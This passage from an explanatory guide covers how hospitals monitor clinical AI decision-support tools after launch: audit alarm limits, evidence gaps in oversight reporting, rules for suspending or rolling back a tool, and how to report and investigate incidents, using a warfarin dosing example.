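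Suppose auditors check 100 accepted recommendations a month and normally find four wrong. If they set an alarm limit of eight errors, they will reach it by chance in about one month in 21. If the true error rate doubles to 8%, they will reach it in slightly over half of months, so they may take two or three months to notice. With a limit of six, they would notice sooner but have a false alarm about every fifth month. Reaching the limit should therefore lead to a larger audit, not to immediate suspension.

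Researchers haven't established the right limits. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, leaves open which measures should trigger action, so each hospital has to choose its own and revise them.

### None of 12 studies reported ongoing oversight

Published accounts of AI in use rarely describe this kind of monitoring. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of clinical AI deployments in which none of 12 studies reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing.

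Monitoring after launch may have happened without being reported, so the finding doesn't support Yesil's conclusion that it was "entirely absent". A study may have ended on the day the tool went live, or its report may have left out a monthly audit meeting. Such gaps are common. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a review of a different set of studies, found that they covered a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items in a reporting guideline. None stated whether the AI, the equipment or the users had made any errors, which doesn't mean that there were none. Yesil's sample is also small. Even if the twelve studies were a random sample of deployments, the true share with formal oversight to report could be as high as 22%.

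Surveys of hospitals are better evidence of missing oversight, and they show a gap. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and 47.4% did not evaluate its accuracy in use. The figures don't show how many of the hospitals that monitored their AI gave clinicians a formal part in doing so.

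There is little research on how monitoring works in practice. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found 18 relevant studies and describe the direct evidence from live care as limited. They did not search systematically for hospitals' own reports, so they may have missed some accounts. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) is an exception. It describes an AI agent in an electronic health record whose operators combined controlled experiments, clinicians' feedback and technical monitoring in one continuous system.

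A hospital can check whether an AI tool is being overseen by asking for the name of its clinical owner, the date and result of its last audit, and one change that followed. If nobody can provide these, the oversight itself is missing.

### When to suspend a tool

Before a tool is released, the hospital should agree on rules for suspending it, since otherwise it will keep giving advice while people argue about whether a fault is serious. The following rules are a starting point.

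| What staff find | What they do |
|---|---|
| Outputs appear under the wrong patients' names, or an essential input fails without a warning on the screen | Suspend the whole tool at once |
| An update has gone live without the hospital's checks | Return to the previous version, or suspend the tool |
| A patient comes to serious harm and the advice may have contributed | Suspend that function until the clinical owner knows whether other patients face the same risk |
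| The fault affects one patient group, ward or device | Withdraw the tool there and look for the fault elsewhere |
| An audit figure crosses its limit | Keep the tool on and finish a larger audit within a week |
| The larger audit confirms the problem | Restrict or suspend the tool |

The senior nurse on duty at night can apply the first rule without waiting for the owner. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends a defined way back to an earlier version or to a "human-only pathway", meaning care without the tool. Returning to the earlier version helps only if the fault came with the update. If a laboratory connection is sending wrong results, both versions will receive them. Staff also need to rehearse working without the tool, for example by spending a morning dosing warfarin from a printed chart.

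An engineer should find the cause and test the repair on stored cases before anyone switches the tool back on. A short period of silent running then shows whether the repair works on live data. The owner, not the vendor, approves the restart and tells staff what went wrong.

### Reporting incidents

Staff should report any harm in which an AI output may have played a part, including harm that occurred after they rejected correct advice or received no alert. They should also report near misses, such as a dangerous dose that a doctor spotted and rejected, because the next doctor may approve it.

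A fault report is useful only if investigators can reconstruct what the clinician saw. The score may soon change, so the "Report a fault" button should save the screen automatically, along with the software version, the inputs and their times. The clinician then only has to add what she did and why.

She tells the person in charge of the shift at once if other patients may be at risk, and the clinical owner hears about it the same day. The owner informs the vendor promptly, because other hospitals may be using the same faulty version, and reports serious incidents to the authorities where the law requires it.

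*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* advises investigators to reconstruct the whole pathway, not only ask whether the model was right. Suppose a doctor accepts a lower warfarin dose for a woman with a mechanical heart valve, and a clot causes a stroke. Recording only that the doctor accepted wrong advice would be accurate but wouldn't prevent a recurrence. Investigators need to know whether her INR target was in the record, whether the screen showed that the software had assumed a different one, how many patients the doctor had to see that morning and whether anyone had reported the same fault before. If the target was in a scanned letter that the software can't read, the hospital can have staff enter targets by hand and search for other patients whose targets are in scanned letters.
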